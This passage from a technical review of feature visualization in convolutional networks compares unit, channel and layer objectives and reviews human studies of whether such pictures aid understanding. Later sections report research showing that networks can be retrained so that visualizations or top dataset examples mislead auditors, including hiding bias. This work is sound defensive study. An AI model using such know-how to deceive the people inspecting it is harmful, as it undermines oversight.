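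A stride hinders a unit objective little, because the ascent can place the pattern wherever the chosen unit responds most. For a channel objective, the stride can affect the spacing between copies of the pattern. Copies separated by a multiple of the combined stride align with the grid in the same way, so all of them can be in the best position. Some of the regularity in a channel picture may therefore come from the grid.

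### How many copies fit in the image

Image size affects the two objectives differently, because a larger image gives a channel more units but leaves a unit objective with one. If $N$ is the image width, $P$ the combined padding on each side, $r$ the receptive field and $S$ the combined stride, the number of positions along one axis is

$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{N+2P-r}{S}\right\rfloor+1$$

The table uses the values for AlexNet's last pooling layer, which are $S=32$, $r=195$ and $P=64$. Its last column uses 70 pixels, the average width of the region that Zhou and colleagues found to matter in this layer.

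| Image width (pixels) | Grid | Units in the channel | Separate 195-pixel fields that fit | Separate 70-pixel regions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 195 | 5 × 5 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| 227 | 6 × 6 | 36 | 1 | 9 |
| 451 | 13 × 13 | 169 | 4 | 36 |
| 899 | 27 × 27 | 729 | 16 | 144 |

If the image is 67 to 98 pixels wide, the channel has only one unit, so maximizing the unit and maximizing the channel are the same objective. Both give the same picture if the starting image and settings are the same.

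The unit and channel pictures should become similar when the image is about as large as the receptive field. At a width of 195 pixels, the middle unit's field exactly covers the image. The channel objective still includes 24 other units, but even a corner unit's field covers 45 percent of the image, so all 25 depend on many of the same pixels.

Whether the pictures agree depends on the feature. If one large pattern activates most of the units, it suits both objectives. If the pattern is only about 70 pixels wide, four copies fit in the image, and the channel objective can still favor repetition. In a network without padding, an image as wide as the receptive field would give the channel a single position, so the pictures would agree exactly.

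At 899 pixels, the unit's receptive field covers less than 5 percent of the image, while the image has room for at least 16 copies of the channel's pattern. So the contrast between the unit's one small object and the channel's repeated pattern depends partly on image size.

Small images can make it hard to see the difference between maximizing a unit and maximizing a channel. A Lucid notebook that reproduces some of the results in *Feature Visualization* maximizes channel 452 of mixed4b on images 64 pixels wide. At that size the layer has 16 positions (4 by 4), and its largest receptive fields are 235 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide would have 196 positions, so the same channel objective could reward many more copies of the feature.

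### Jitter moves the target of a unit objective

*Feature Visualization* made most of its images with 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, on scaled frequencies and separated colors. Each step added a 16-pixel margin to avoid edge artifacts, applied the random transformations described earlier (a shift of up to 16 pixels, scaling within 5 percent, rotation within 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels), and then cropped the margin.

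The position of a unit is fixed in the network, so when the image shifts, the unit's receptive field covers a different part of the picture. For a layer with a stride of 1 and no border effects, shifting the image by $\delta$ pixels has the same effect as choosing a unit $\delta$ places away. If $m$ shifts are equally likely, the average objective along one axis is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\delta}a_i(T_\delta x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\delta}a_{i-\delta}(x)$$

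where $T_\delta$ shifts the image. The right side is the mean of $m$ neighboring units in the channel. Over many steps, jitter therefore turns a unit objective into a channel objective on a small window.

Jitter alone makes repetition the better solution for a unit objective in the case of the filter −1, 2, −1 on a signal of eight values with joined ends. Without jitter, the best signal of norm 1 is one copy of the filter. Suppose the program shifts the signal by 0, 1 or 2 places with equal probability. After the ReLU, one copy can then reach an average of at most 0.95, while two overlapping copies, in proportions −1 2 −2 2 −1 0 0 0, reach 1.25, the highest possible average.

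The size of this effect depends on the stride. The two shifts in the 2017 settings together span at least 24 pixels. This equals three grid steps in GoogLeNet's 28 × 28 layers, where neighboring units are 8 pixels apart, but less than one in the 7 × 7 layers. The receptive fields in layer 3a are at most 59 pixels wide, so over many optimization steps the target covers a region at least 83 pixels wide, with about twice the area of a single receptive field.

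A channel sum barely changes when the image shifts, because each copy of the pattern then activates other units in the same channel, which the sum also includes. The sum changes more when a copy crosses the border or when a pattern's activation depends on its alignment with the stride.

Jitter helps reduce noise because of this second exception. In Zhang's pooling example, the channel sum was 4 at one alignment and 2 at the other, so it averages 3 under random shifts. A pattern with a sum of 3.5 at both alignments would score lower than this one without jitter but higher with it. Jitter therefore favors patterns that keep their activation when they move.

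A unit objective can keep this benefit if the target moves with the image. For example, if the image shifts by 20 pixels and the layer has a stride of 16, the program could maximize the next unit in the direction of the shift. The pattern would then be 4 pixels from its usual place in the receptive field instead of 20.

### Random scaling and rotation

Translation equivariance does not cover changes in size or angle, so scaling and rotation affect both objectives. Under the 2017 settings, a pattern 100 pixels wide varies between 95 and 105 pixels and tilts by up to 5 degrees. The ascent favors patterns that remain effective when resized and tilted this way. If a channel responds only to a very precise size or angle, the picture may make it look less selective than it is.

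These transformations also move parts of the image. If the program scales and rotates around the center, a point 112 pixels away moves by up to 5.6 pixels through scaling and about 10 pixels through rotation, while the center stays in place. The target therefore moves for a unit near the edge but not for a center unit. For a channel objective, copies of the pattern near the edges move further than copies in the middle, but the sum includes the units they move to.

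Scaling can also change the number of units. If the program doesn't crop the enlarged image back to its original size, a 5 percent increase in width and height adds about 10 percent more units to each channel. This affects a channel sum more than a channel mean.

Published settings vary. In its run with the most transformations, the Lucid tutorial scales the image to between 80 and 119 percent of its size and rotates it by up to 10 degrees, although most of the rotations are 2 degrees or less. The Lucid notebook for the 2017 results shifts the image by only 1 pixel in one run. Two pictures of the same channel can therefore differ just because their transformations differ.

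### Settings for a fair comparison

Lucent's documentation predicts repeated features for a channel and a single one for a unit, but in place of pictures it has the note "TODO: add images". A fair test of the prediction would change only the objective and keep the following the same:

- The network, layer and channel, including whether the activation is taken before or after the ReLU, and the network's padding.
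- The image size, reported together with the stride and receptive field. Comparing two or three sizes would show how much of the contrast comes from the room available for copies.
- The starting image, preferably with several random starts.
- The parameterization, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps.
- The strength of any penalty relative to the activations.
- The random transformations, with the same sequence of shifts, sizes and angles in both runs. Since jitter changes the unit objective itself, the comparison also needs a pair of runs without it.

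The unit should be at the center of the grid, where it is farthest from the padding. Visualizing a second unit of the same channel a few positions away is a useful check. If the two images differ in more than the pattern's location, one position is not enough to represent the channel.

After the ascent, the program should run both pictures through the network without transformations and record the unit's activation and the channel mean. Each picture should score higher than the other on the objective it was optimized for. If the picture optimized for the channel activates the unit more than the unit's own picture does, the ascent for the unit has stopped at a poor local maximum, and one can learn little about the objectives by comparing the pictures.

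## What each picture shows about a feature

Two pictures of the same channel that differ only in the objective support different conclusions about it. In both cases, gradient ascent shows that a pattern can activate the chosen part of the network, but not that every element of it is necessary or that no other pattern would work.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that a picture establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in it to raise the activation. But with scaled frequencies, color also spreads to areas that don't affect the unit, and under a channel objective, part of the picture is there to activate other units in the channel. *Zoom In* pairs the picture with dataset examples to test what activates the channel in practice and whether it also responds to something else. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) also advises combining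 the two, and recommends pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

| Objective | What the picture supports | Tempting error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A preferred pattern and its layout within the receptive field | Concluding that the feature is the object in the picture | Cover parts of the object, and look at dataset examples |
| Channel | A pattern that the shared filter responds to when it can repeat | Concluding that the channel detects a texture | Isolate one copy, and look at the picture's activation map |
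| Layer | The level of abstraction of the layer's features | Reading the objects as a list of those features | Measure how much each channel contributes |

### When the picture contains one object

The layout of an optimized picture can distinguish between explanations that fit the same photographs. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discusses channel 409 of GoogLeNet's layer 4b, which is active for photographs of dogs. The channel might detect dog heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, and most dog photographs contain all three. The optimized picture combined a snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure, which supports the dog-head explanation. The picture's label gives no position, so it may have been a channel picture. Channel pictures can also show layout, as long as the copies of the feature don't distort one another.

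*Feature Visualization* concludes that channel 143 of mixed4a responds mostly to fur texture, although the first picture of the channel suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. The article then optimized several pictures of the channel together, with a reward for being different from each other. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The photographs that activated the channel included one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

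The reward for diversity uses a table $G$ for each picture, which measures how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G_{c,d}=\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j,c}\,a_{i,j,d},\qquad D=-\sum_{m}\sum_{n\ne m}\cos\!\left(G^{(m)},G^{(n)}\right)$$

The program treats each table as one long list of numbers and raises $D$ by making the lists less similar. Because $G$ sums over all positions, moving a pattern barely changes it, so the pictures have to differ in content. According to the article, this pressure can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. The absence of a part is therefore better evidence about the channel than its presence. If a picture without eyes activates the channel about as strongly, eyes aren't necessary to activate it.

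Covering works in a similar way for a unit picture. A researcher can paint over the eyes in the finished picture with the surrounding color and measure the unit's activation again. If the activation hardly changes, the eyes were not essential to it, even though the ascent produced them.

The object may also be only one of several things that activate the channel. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, according to Olah and colleagues. A picture of a cat's face would be correct for this channel but would not show that it also responds to cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* looks for such cases by grouping the 1,000 validation images that activate a unit most, or crops of them for units with small receptive fields. It averages 15 images near the center of each group and starts a separate ascent from each average. It found units with several kinds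 of preferred image in every layer, and more variety in higher layers. Different starting images can also give different pictures for other reasons, so each picture should be shown with the activation it reaches.

The rendering method can also cause a picture to show a single object. The same paper's center-biased regularization, mentioned earlier, updates the middle of the image more than the edges. It produced a picture of one central milk can for a class score, even though a class score isn't tied to any position in the image. Before treating a lone, centered object as a property of the network, a researcher should check whether it still appears without a method that favors the center.

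The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes in detail a larger-scale check called Network Dissection. It uses about 60,000 images in which people have labeled objects, parts, textures and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method marks the places where activation is in the top 0.5 percent and compares them with the labeled areas. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, and a channel counts as a detector of a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. For two areas of equal size, that threshold requires only about 8 percent of each to overlap.

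One channel in GoogLeNet's layer 4e scores 0.203 for dogs, the score two equal areas would get if they overlapped by about a third. But a fur detector would also be active mostly on dogs, so the score alone can't show whether the channel detects dogs or a texture that dogs have. Covering parts of a picture, or testing fur without a dog, tests this more directly.

### When the pattern repeats

When Zhu and Cangelosi maximized the ladybug and butterfly classes in MobileNet, a small image classifier, the pictures contained clusters of those insects. They take this repetition to indicate that the network relies strongly on local features. They also suggest that the tiling in pictures of its middle and deep channels may help it recognize things in different poses and sizes. But the tiling is in the optimized images, and a sum over positions favors copies of a pattern whether or not the network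 uses repetition for anything.

Like GoogLeNet, MobileNet computes its class scores from channel averages, so copies can raise those scores too. The two larger convolutional networks in the study also average their channels, yet Zhu and Cangelosi describe the pictures from those networks as more coherent. Averaging therefore can't explain the whole difference. MobileNet's last convolutional layer has receptive fields 315 pixels wide by the formula given earlier, narrower than those of the two larger networks, so the local-feature explanation may be right. Testing it would require measuring how the networks respond to altered images, such as a ladybug with its parts rearranged.

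The earlier example with eight values shows how a repeated pattern can suggest the wrong feature. Stripes scored highest on the channel objective only because they contain the most peaks. They look like a texture, but the filter responds more strongly to one isolated peak.

For a real channel, the size of the copies is the first thing to check. If two neighboring copies together span more pixels than the receptive field (59 pixels in GoogLeNet's layer 3a), no unit can cover both completely, so the repetition mainly reflects the objective. Each copy could still be a piece of texture.

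If several copies fit within one receptive field, a researcher can keep one copy in its original place, replace the others with gray, and measure the unit that was most active there. If the activation doesn't change, the unit didn't need the other copies. A large drop would be evidence for a texture or some other repeated arrangement, though the new gray borders could cause part of the drop.

In the activation map of the finished picture, separate peaks, one for each copy of a pattern, suggest a detector for a localized pattern, while high values throughout suggest a texture detector. This only works if the map is fine enough to separate the peaks. In GoogLeNet's last layers, neighboring units are 32 pixels apart, so copies less than about 64 pixels apart may not leave a low value between their peaks.

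Repetition in a unit picture is better evidence of a texture detector. The objective includes only that unit's activation, so copies inside its receptive field probably help activate it. One example is the VGG-19 unit Cadena and colleagues found that prefers a grid of lines. Jitter weakens this inference because it effectively adds neighboring units to the objective. A unit that adds up evidence for an object across its receptive field could also favor several copies of the object.

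A picture made by maximizing one channel may also strongly activate others. *Feature Visualization I* recorded the mean activation of every channel in GoogLeNet's layer 5a while maximizing channel 5. Another channel, near number 350, rose almost as high. *Feature Visualization I* infers that the two channels detect similar features, but the picture could instead contain separate things that activate each channel. Isolating the areas where each channel is active and measuring both channels on each area would help distinguish these explanations.

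### Objects in a layer picture

A picture made by maximizing a whole layer gives a general idea of how abstract the layer's features are. In GoogLeNet, for example, some layers produce brushstrokes and others produce animals. A fair comparison of two layers uses the same starting photograph, octaves and number of steps, since each affects what appears.

The objects in the picture are not a list of the layer's features. A dog can appear from separate channels for fur, eyes and snouts, even if the layer has no channel for whole dogs. Many features also don't appear in the picture at all, as in blbadger's run with 768 channels.

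A simple way to check how much of the layer the picture represents is to calculate each channel's share of the objective:

$$s_c=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j,c}^2}{\sum_{i,j,d}a_{i,j,d}^2}$$

If $s_c$ is channel $c$'s share of the objective, $1/\sum_c s_c^2$ estimates how many channels dominate. If ten of the 512 channels in layer 4c each have 8 percent of the objective and the others share the remaining 20 percent equally, the estimate is about 16, so the picture would mostly reflect a small part of the layer.

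The shares should also be calculated for the starting photograph, because some channels may have been dominant before the ascent began. The channels whose shares grew most are good candidates for separate pictures. Repeating the procedure from several photographs would show which of these channels depend on the starting image.

### Kobayashi and Shouno's comparison

Kobayashi and Shouno made unit and channel pictures with the same settings and compared the unit pictures with real image crops. They trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet and show results for channel 18 in the first pooling layer and in the layers they number 3 and 7. They maximized the center unit for the unit picture and the channel mean for the channel picture. Both runs started from an all-zero image and used 31 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.1.

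Their reference for a unit is an average of real crops. If $r_i$ is the unit's receptive field and $X^+$ is the set of $N$ validation images for which the unit is active, the average is

$$\bar{x}^{\,i}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in X^+}x[r_i]$$

where $x[r_i]$ is the part of image $x$ inside the receptive field. The unit pictures resembled these averages, and in higher layers they showed more detail than the averages did. The channel pictures looked good but varied with experimental conditions that Kobayashi and Shouno do not specify. They conclude that averages and optimized pictures both describe the lower layers well but are harder to use for higher ones.

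Simple mathematics would predict some of the agreement in the lower layers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w$, and the crops are Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The average of the crops that give a positive value is then proportional to $\Sigma w$. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so multiplying by $\Sigma$ blurs the weights, and the average crop would look like a blurred version of the pattern that gradient ascent finds. Deeper units are less linear, so agreement there would be more informative, but the averages are too vague to confirm the extra detail in the optimized pictures.

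The Adam optimizer changes pixels with weak and strong gradients at similar rates, so the contrast in the unit pictures is a poor guide to how much each pixel matters. The pictures can still show which pixels should become lighter or darker.

The all-zero start may have affected the channel pictures more. Away from the borders, all units in the channel start with the same activation, and the three layers have a combined stride of 4, so the first step produces a pattern that repeats every four pixels there. Larger structures can develop only as differences spread inward from the borders or tiny rounding errors grow. This makes the result sensitive to image size, padding and the number of steps, which may partly explain why the pictures varied.

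The study has no comparable test of the channel pictures, because each average covers one receptive field and a channel picture covers the whole image.

### One position or the whole channel

In *DeepDream at the Neuron Level*, Fu (2023) argues that scientific work should target a single position. Maximizing a channel amplifies its preferred feature everywhere in the image, and few real images contain the same feature at every location. Fu therefore considers the method an artistic tool unless researchers restrict it to one unit. Studying one unit also makes it easier to compare the network with the brain, where researchers record from individual cells.

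Fu tested the unit objective on AlexNet, starting from either an all-zero image or the patch from 50,000 ImageNet images that activated the unit most. In the second case, Fu subtracted the original patch from the result to leave only what the ascent had added. Fu used plain gradient ascent without momentum because Adam produced noisy pictures that emphasized unimportant areas.

In the first convolutional layer, the two results were nearly identical. For channel 2 of the second layer, both showed a bright, ball-shaped object toward the left of the receptive field. For channel 23 of the fourth layer, they did not resemble each other and were harder to interpret. The pixel-by-pixel correlation between the results was perfect in the first layer and fell sharply in later layers.

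The perfect score follows from the design of the test. Before its ReLU, a first-layer unit has the same gradient $w$ for every image, so $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$ add exactly $T\epsilon w$ to any starting image. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on which earlier units are active, and a blank image and a photograph activate different units.

The drop probably exaggerates the disagreement, though. The best patch already contains much of what the unit prefers, so the ascent may add only what is missing, and the subtraction then removes what both pictures share. Correlation also penalizes small displacements, so two identical sets of stripes have a correlation of −1 if one is shifted by half a period. Fu questions whether the measure is valid. Even so, the fourth-layer result shows that choosing a single position does not guarantee a single answer, so a researcher should try several starts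 for a unit as well.

Fu's premise is also stronger for some features than for others. Photographs rarely contain a face at every position, but grass, fur and cloth can fill a frame. For features like these, a channel picture may be closer to a real image than a picture of one unit surrounded by gray. Training also adjusts one filter for the whole channel rather than a separate one for each unit, so a claim about the feature applies to the channel even if the evidence comes from one unit.

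Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a similar move toward smaller parts of the network. DeepDream showed what was "interesting to the network", while the 2017 work showed what individual neurons do. Its examples include detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. But most of the 2017 pictures were made by maximizing a channel. Fu calls this DeepDream, and so is criticizing much the same method that Google presents as the advance over DeepDream. Both reject the whole layer as a way to study individual features, but they disagree about whether to narrow the target further, from a channel to a unit.

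The main practical argument for visualizing channels is that there are far fewer of them than units. *Learned Features* accepts that a picture for every unit would give the most information, but says networks often have millions of units. The nine layers in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* have 5,488 channels and about 1.24 million units, or roughly 225 units per channel. Even for channels alone, one picture for high activation, one for low activation and eight dataset examples per channel add up to more than 50,000 images.

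OpenAI created Microscope, a public collection of pictures for several vision networks, partly because producing pictures systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

These numbers are a reason to make one picture per channel, but the channel objective is not the only way to do that. Units in a channel share their weights, so a researcher could instead maximize only the center unit of each channel, which would also take 5,488 pictures. The channel objective's advantages over this method are the ones described earlier, such as not having to choose a position.

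The better choice therefore depends on how the researcher will use the picture. Olah describes using pictures as "variable names", because a picture is easier to remember than a label such as 4b:409. A channel picture is usually good enough for this. Center-unit pictures from several starts are better evidence for claims about how parts fit together within a receptive field, and the researcher needs them only for the channels under close study.

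## Tests of whether the pictures inform or mislead

In most comparisons of unit and channel pictures, a few researchers judged examples by eye. Three related studies between 2020 and 2023 instead measured whether people could use optimized pictures to predict how a network responds to photographs. All three used the channel objective, which is also used to make most published pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

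*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments on GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, either optimized pictures or dataset examples, and had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

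The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. The second covered 80 channels, had ten experts and 13 laypeople as participants, and varied the number of reference images. The table gives some of the results, with ranges of two standard errors.

| Reference images | Accuracy with optimized pictures | Accuracy with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
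| Nine with high and nine with low activation, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activation, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One with high activation, second experiment | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to chance without reference images, so the optimized pictures did help. But dataset examples helped more, and people who answered correctly were about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels that looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones. A single picture left people wrong about a third of the time (last row), which matters for catalogs that show one picture per channel.

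Each optimized picture maximized or minimized the channel's mean activation before the ReLU, averaged over all positions. Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by the same mean. The correct photograph always came from the top 110 and the wrong one from the bottom 20.

Ranking by the mean favors photographs in which the feature covers a large area. On a 14 × 14 grid, a photograph that gives one unit an activation of 20 and all others 0 has a mean of about 0.1, so it ranks far below a photograph that gives every unit an activation of 1. The dataset examples in this experiment were therefore biased toward widespread features, as the optimized pictures were.

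The mean before the ReLU also ignores how GoogLeNet's 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters arrange their weights. The correct answers came from this mean, so participants didn't need to know the arrangement to get them right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between channels with these filters and channels with 1 × 1 filters, but that doesn't show that the arrangement is unimportant.

Dataset examples arguably have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of such explanations is to understand how a network handles natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but the result doesn't show which kind of image better isolates the cause of an activation, which is the main advantage that supporters of optimized pictures claim.

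### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a uniform square of 90 by 90 pixels. The square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. If a feature visualization shows what causes the activation, it should help people make this choice.

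The experiment used 18 channels, two from each of nine layers, and involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Crowd workers were right 60 percent of the time without reference images and 67 percent of the time with optimized pictures. They were right 66 or 67 percent of the time with dataset examples, with a mixture of dataset examples and optimized pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The differences between these kinds of reference image were not statistically significant.

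The two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Simple rules did almost as well as people who saw the pictures. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible was correct about 63 percent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. Much of people's accuracy may therefore have come from general knowledge about photographs.

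The pictures again maximized a channel's mean, and the same mean determined which photographs to use and which copy was correct. If the task had used one fixed unit in an early layer, anyone who knew the unit's position could often have chosen correctly without seeing a picture. For example, a unit in layer 3a has a receptive field at most 59 pixels wide, so a 90-pixel square could cover all of it. A fair version for unit pictures would use a smaller square and photographs cropped to the receptive field.

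The experiment also offers little evidence about layout, because the square covered 16 percent of the photograph, too much in many images to separate an eye from the fur around it. A picture made by maximizing a single unit might help more with such fine distinctions, but the study didn't test this.

### More networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 channels and other units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. Participants who saw dataset examples chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between networks. Optimized pictures helped less than dataset examples in all seven networks tested with them. The researchers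 left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because the usual method didn't produce coherent pictures for them.

In a harder version of the test, which covered two versions of ResNet-50, participants compared photographs near the 99th percentile of activation with equally moderate ones from the low end of the range, instead of comparing the most extreme photographs. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimized pictures and also fell sharply with dataset examples. Both kinds of reference image show extreme cases, and people could apply little of what they learned from them to photographs that were only slightly less extreme.

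For convolutional networks, the study treats a whole activation map as one unit and uses the map's mean both to make pictures and to rank photographs. Each channel's pictures had to differ from one another as much as possible while activating the channel at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Weak optimization is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

The researchers also tested whether a channel is easier to understand when its activation map has a clear local peak or when its activations are sparse. They found no reliable relationship in either case. If averaging over positions were the main obstacle to understanding small, localized features, one might expect channels with clear peaks to differ from the rest. The result suggests that switching to the unit objective would not solve the problem, but the evidence is weak because the analysis included no unit pictures.

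### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compared unit, channel and layer objectives. Borowski and colleagues list pictures of single units as a topic for future work. Kobayashi and Shouno compared unit and channel pictures, but only by eye.

The existing tests use the mean over the channel to decide which answers are correct, so adding unit pictures to them would not be enough for a fair comparison. In a fair experiment, participants would predict which of two photographs has the higher channel mean and, in a separate set of questions, which of two crops the size of one receptive field activates the center unit more. Each group of participants would see one type of picture and answer both sets. If unit pictures helped more with the crops and channel pictures helped more with the whole photographs, the choice of objective would depend on what the researcher wants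 to predict.

To test layer pictures, researchers would need to ask a different question, such as which of two photographs produces the larger sum of squared activations in the layer. The answer would reveal little about any single feature.

Cost limits experiments of this kind. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly to help others develop automatic tests.

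### Pictures that don't match behavior on photographs

The human experiments test whether people can use a picture, on the assumption that it reflects how the network works. Geirhos and colleagues questioned that assumption by altering networks so that the pictures changed while the networks' behavior on photographs stayed nearly the same. In GoogLeNet, each class score ended up with the picture of a different class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 channels had nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change at all.

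Such alterations are possible because optimized images differ enough from photographs that a network can treat them differently without changing how it handles photographs. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 99.5 percent accuracy, and optimized images also tend to produce much higher activations.

The unit objective would probably not prevent this, because an altered filter affects every unit in its channel, including the center unit. Optimizing a single unit can also often raise its activation higher than optimizing the whole channel raises any one unit. In the earlier example with eight values, the best signal for the unit objective gave a maximum activation of 2.45, compared with 1.41 for the channel objective. If the unusual behavior begins only at very high activations, the unit objective may be more likely to trigger it.

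Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They optimized pictures to maximize its class scores and compared the activations these produced in earlier layers with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored around 0 in the first two-thirds of the network and higher in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a picture optimized for "crocodile" was no more similar to photographs of crocodiles than photographs of flowers or pizza were.

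The objective could have contributed to this result, because GoogLeNet's class scores rise when a pattern is repeated. An image full of crocodile parts activates different positions from a photograph of one crocodile. If the comparison was position by position, some of the mismatch may come from layout rather than from different features. Comparing only each channel's mean activation would remove this effect.

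The choice between a unit and a channel matters more directly for parts of a network that never activate. Geirhos and colleagues call a unit or channel silent if its activation is zero for every image in the ImageNet training set.

| Network | Silent units | Silent channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100,585 (4.36%) | 8 (0.20%) |
| ResNet-50 | 218,994 (2.28%) | 156 (0.69%) |
| ResNet-152 | 669,973 (3.18%) | 433 (0.60%) |
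| GoogLeNet | 11 (under 0.001%) | 0 |

Many of the silent units may belong to silent channels. In ResNet-18, a first-layer channel has 112 × 112 = 12,544 units for an image 224 pixels wide. If all eight silent channels were in that layer, they would account for 100,352 of the 100,585 silent units. The published totals don't show whether all eight are in that layer.

GoogLeNet has 11 units that no training photograph activates, but they must belong to channels that are active at other positions. Maximizing one of these units could still give an ordinary picture, because it shares its filter with active units. A channel picture would represent the filter without drawing attention to that position. Before interpreting a unit picture, a researcher can check that at least some photographs activate the unit.

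Neither objective helps with silent channels. In ResNet-50, their pictures looked as meaningful as those of other channels. A picture shows what could activate a channel, even if the network never uses that response on real images.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that nobody can, in general, predict a network's behavior from such pictures without strong assumptions about it. The basic reason is that two functions can have the same maximum and differ everywhere else. This problem arises whether the objective is a unit, a channel or a layer, because maximizing any of them yields only high-scoring images.

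### Dataset examples can mislead too

Pairing a picture with dataset examples would expose many of these alterations, since the networks still responded normally to photographs. But dataset examples can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change which photographs activate its channels most. In the examples they show from the last convolutional layer, other photographs replaced all the original top examples. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2 percent. They report similar results for EfficientNet, a more recent classifier.

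Researchers have also had some success at making the photographs that most activate a unit appear less biased about attributes such as gender, while the network's predictions remained biased. An auditor who looked only at those photographs could underestimate the network's bias. This is mainly a concern with networks supplied by someone with a reason to hide something, and these results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

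Nanfack and colleagues rank photographs by the squared norm of each activation map, not by its mean, and the two measures can produce different rankings. Suppose one photograph gives a single unit an activation of 10, and another gives 20 units an activation of 2 each, with all other units at zero. The first ranks higher by squared norm (100 against 80), but the second ranks higher by mean, because its activations sum to 40 rather than 10.

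Even so, the disappearance of the original examples probably doesn't depend on this choice. If the squared norm of a map with $HW$ positions is $Q$, then

$$\max_{i,j}|a_{i,j}|\le\sqrt{Q},\qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}|a_{i,j}|\le\sqrt{\frac{Q}{HW}}$$

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 positions. If a photograph's squared norm falls to 1, no unit can exceed 1 and the mean can't exceed 1/13, or about 0.08. So a photograph whose squared norm falls very low also has a low maximum and mean. The photographs that replace it could still differ between pooling methods.

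The study mainly concerns real photographs, so it provides little evidence about whether optimized pictures of units or channels would change in the same way. It does show that a researcher who suspects manipulation needs to check more than the top few photographs. Activations across the whole dataset, including moderate ones, would be harder to disguise.

### Pictures that look more natural

The large gap between optimized images and photographs has led researchers to look for better constraints. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose generating a range of likely images instead of searching for the single best one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ its activation score. Their target distribution is

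$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. Of all distributions with the same average score, this one is closest to natural images as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

The EnergyDPS method approximates $p$ with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. At each step, EnergyDPS also moves the image in a direction that raises the score. The result only approximates the target distribution, because the exact correction at each step is unknown.

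The experiments use a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The program raises the activation of a learned feature that combines many channels and has a 16 × 16 activation map $A$. It reduces the map to

$$s=0.3\max_{i,j}A_{i,j}+0.7\,\frac{1}{256}\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{i,j},0)$$

This is a compromise between a unit objective at the most active position and a channel objective. A feature with an activation of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere scores about 3.03, while one with an activation of 10 everywhere scores 10. With the plain mean, the same two maps would score 0.04 and 10, so the mixture scores a single localized pattern much higher.

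Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that the mixture is more stable than the maximum alone and helps suppress repetitive textures. They also vary the layer, the diffusion model and the guidance strength, but not the mixture's proportions. The program also stops raising the score once the score passes a preset limit, so there is less to gain from adding more copies.

The EnergyDPS paper compares its method with two others on 100 random features. It uses its own implementation of MACO, which optimizes an image directly, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. All three used similar activation levels. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column is the average of four people's scores on a scale from 1 to 4.

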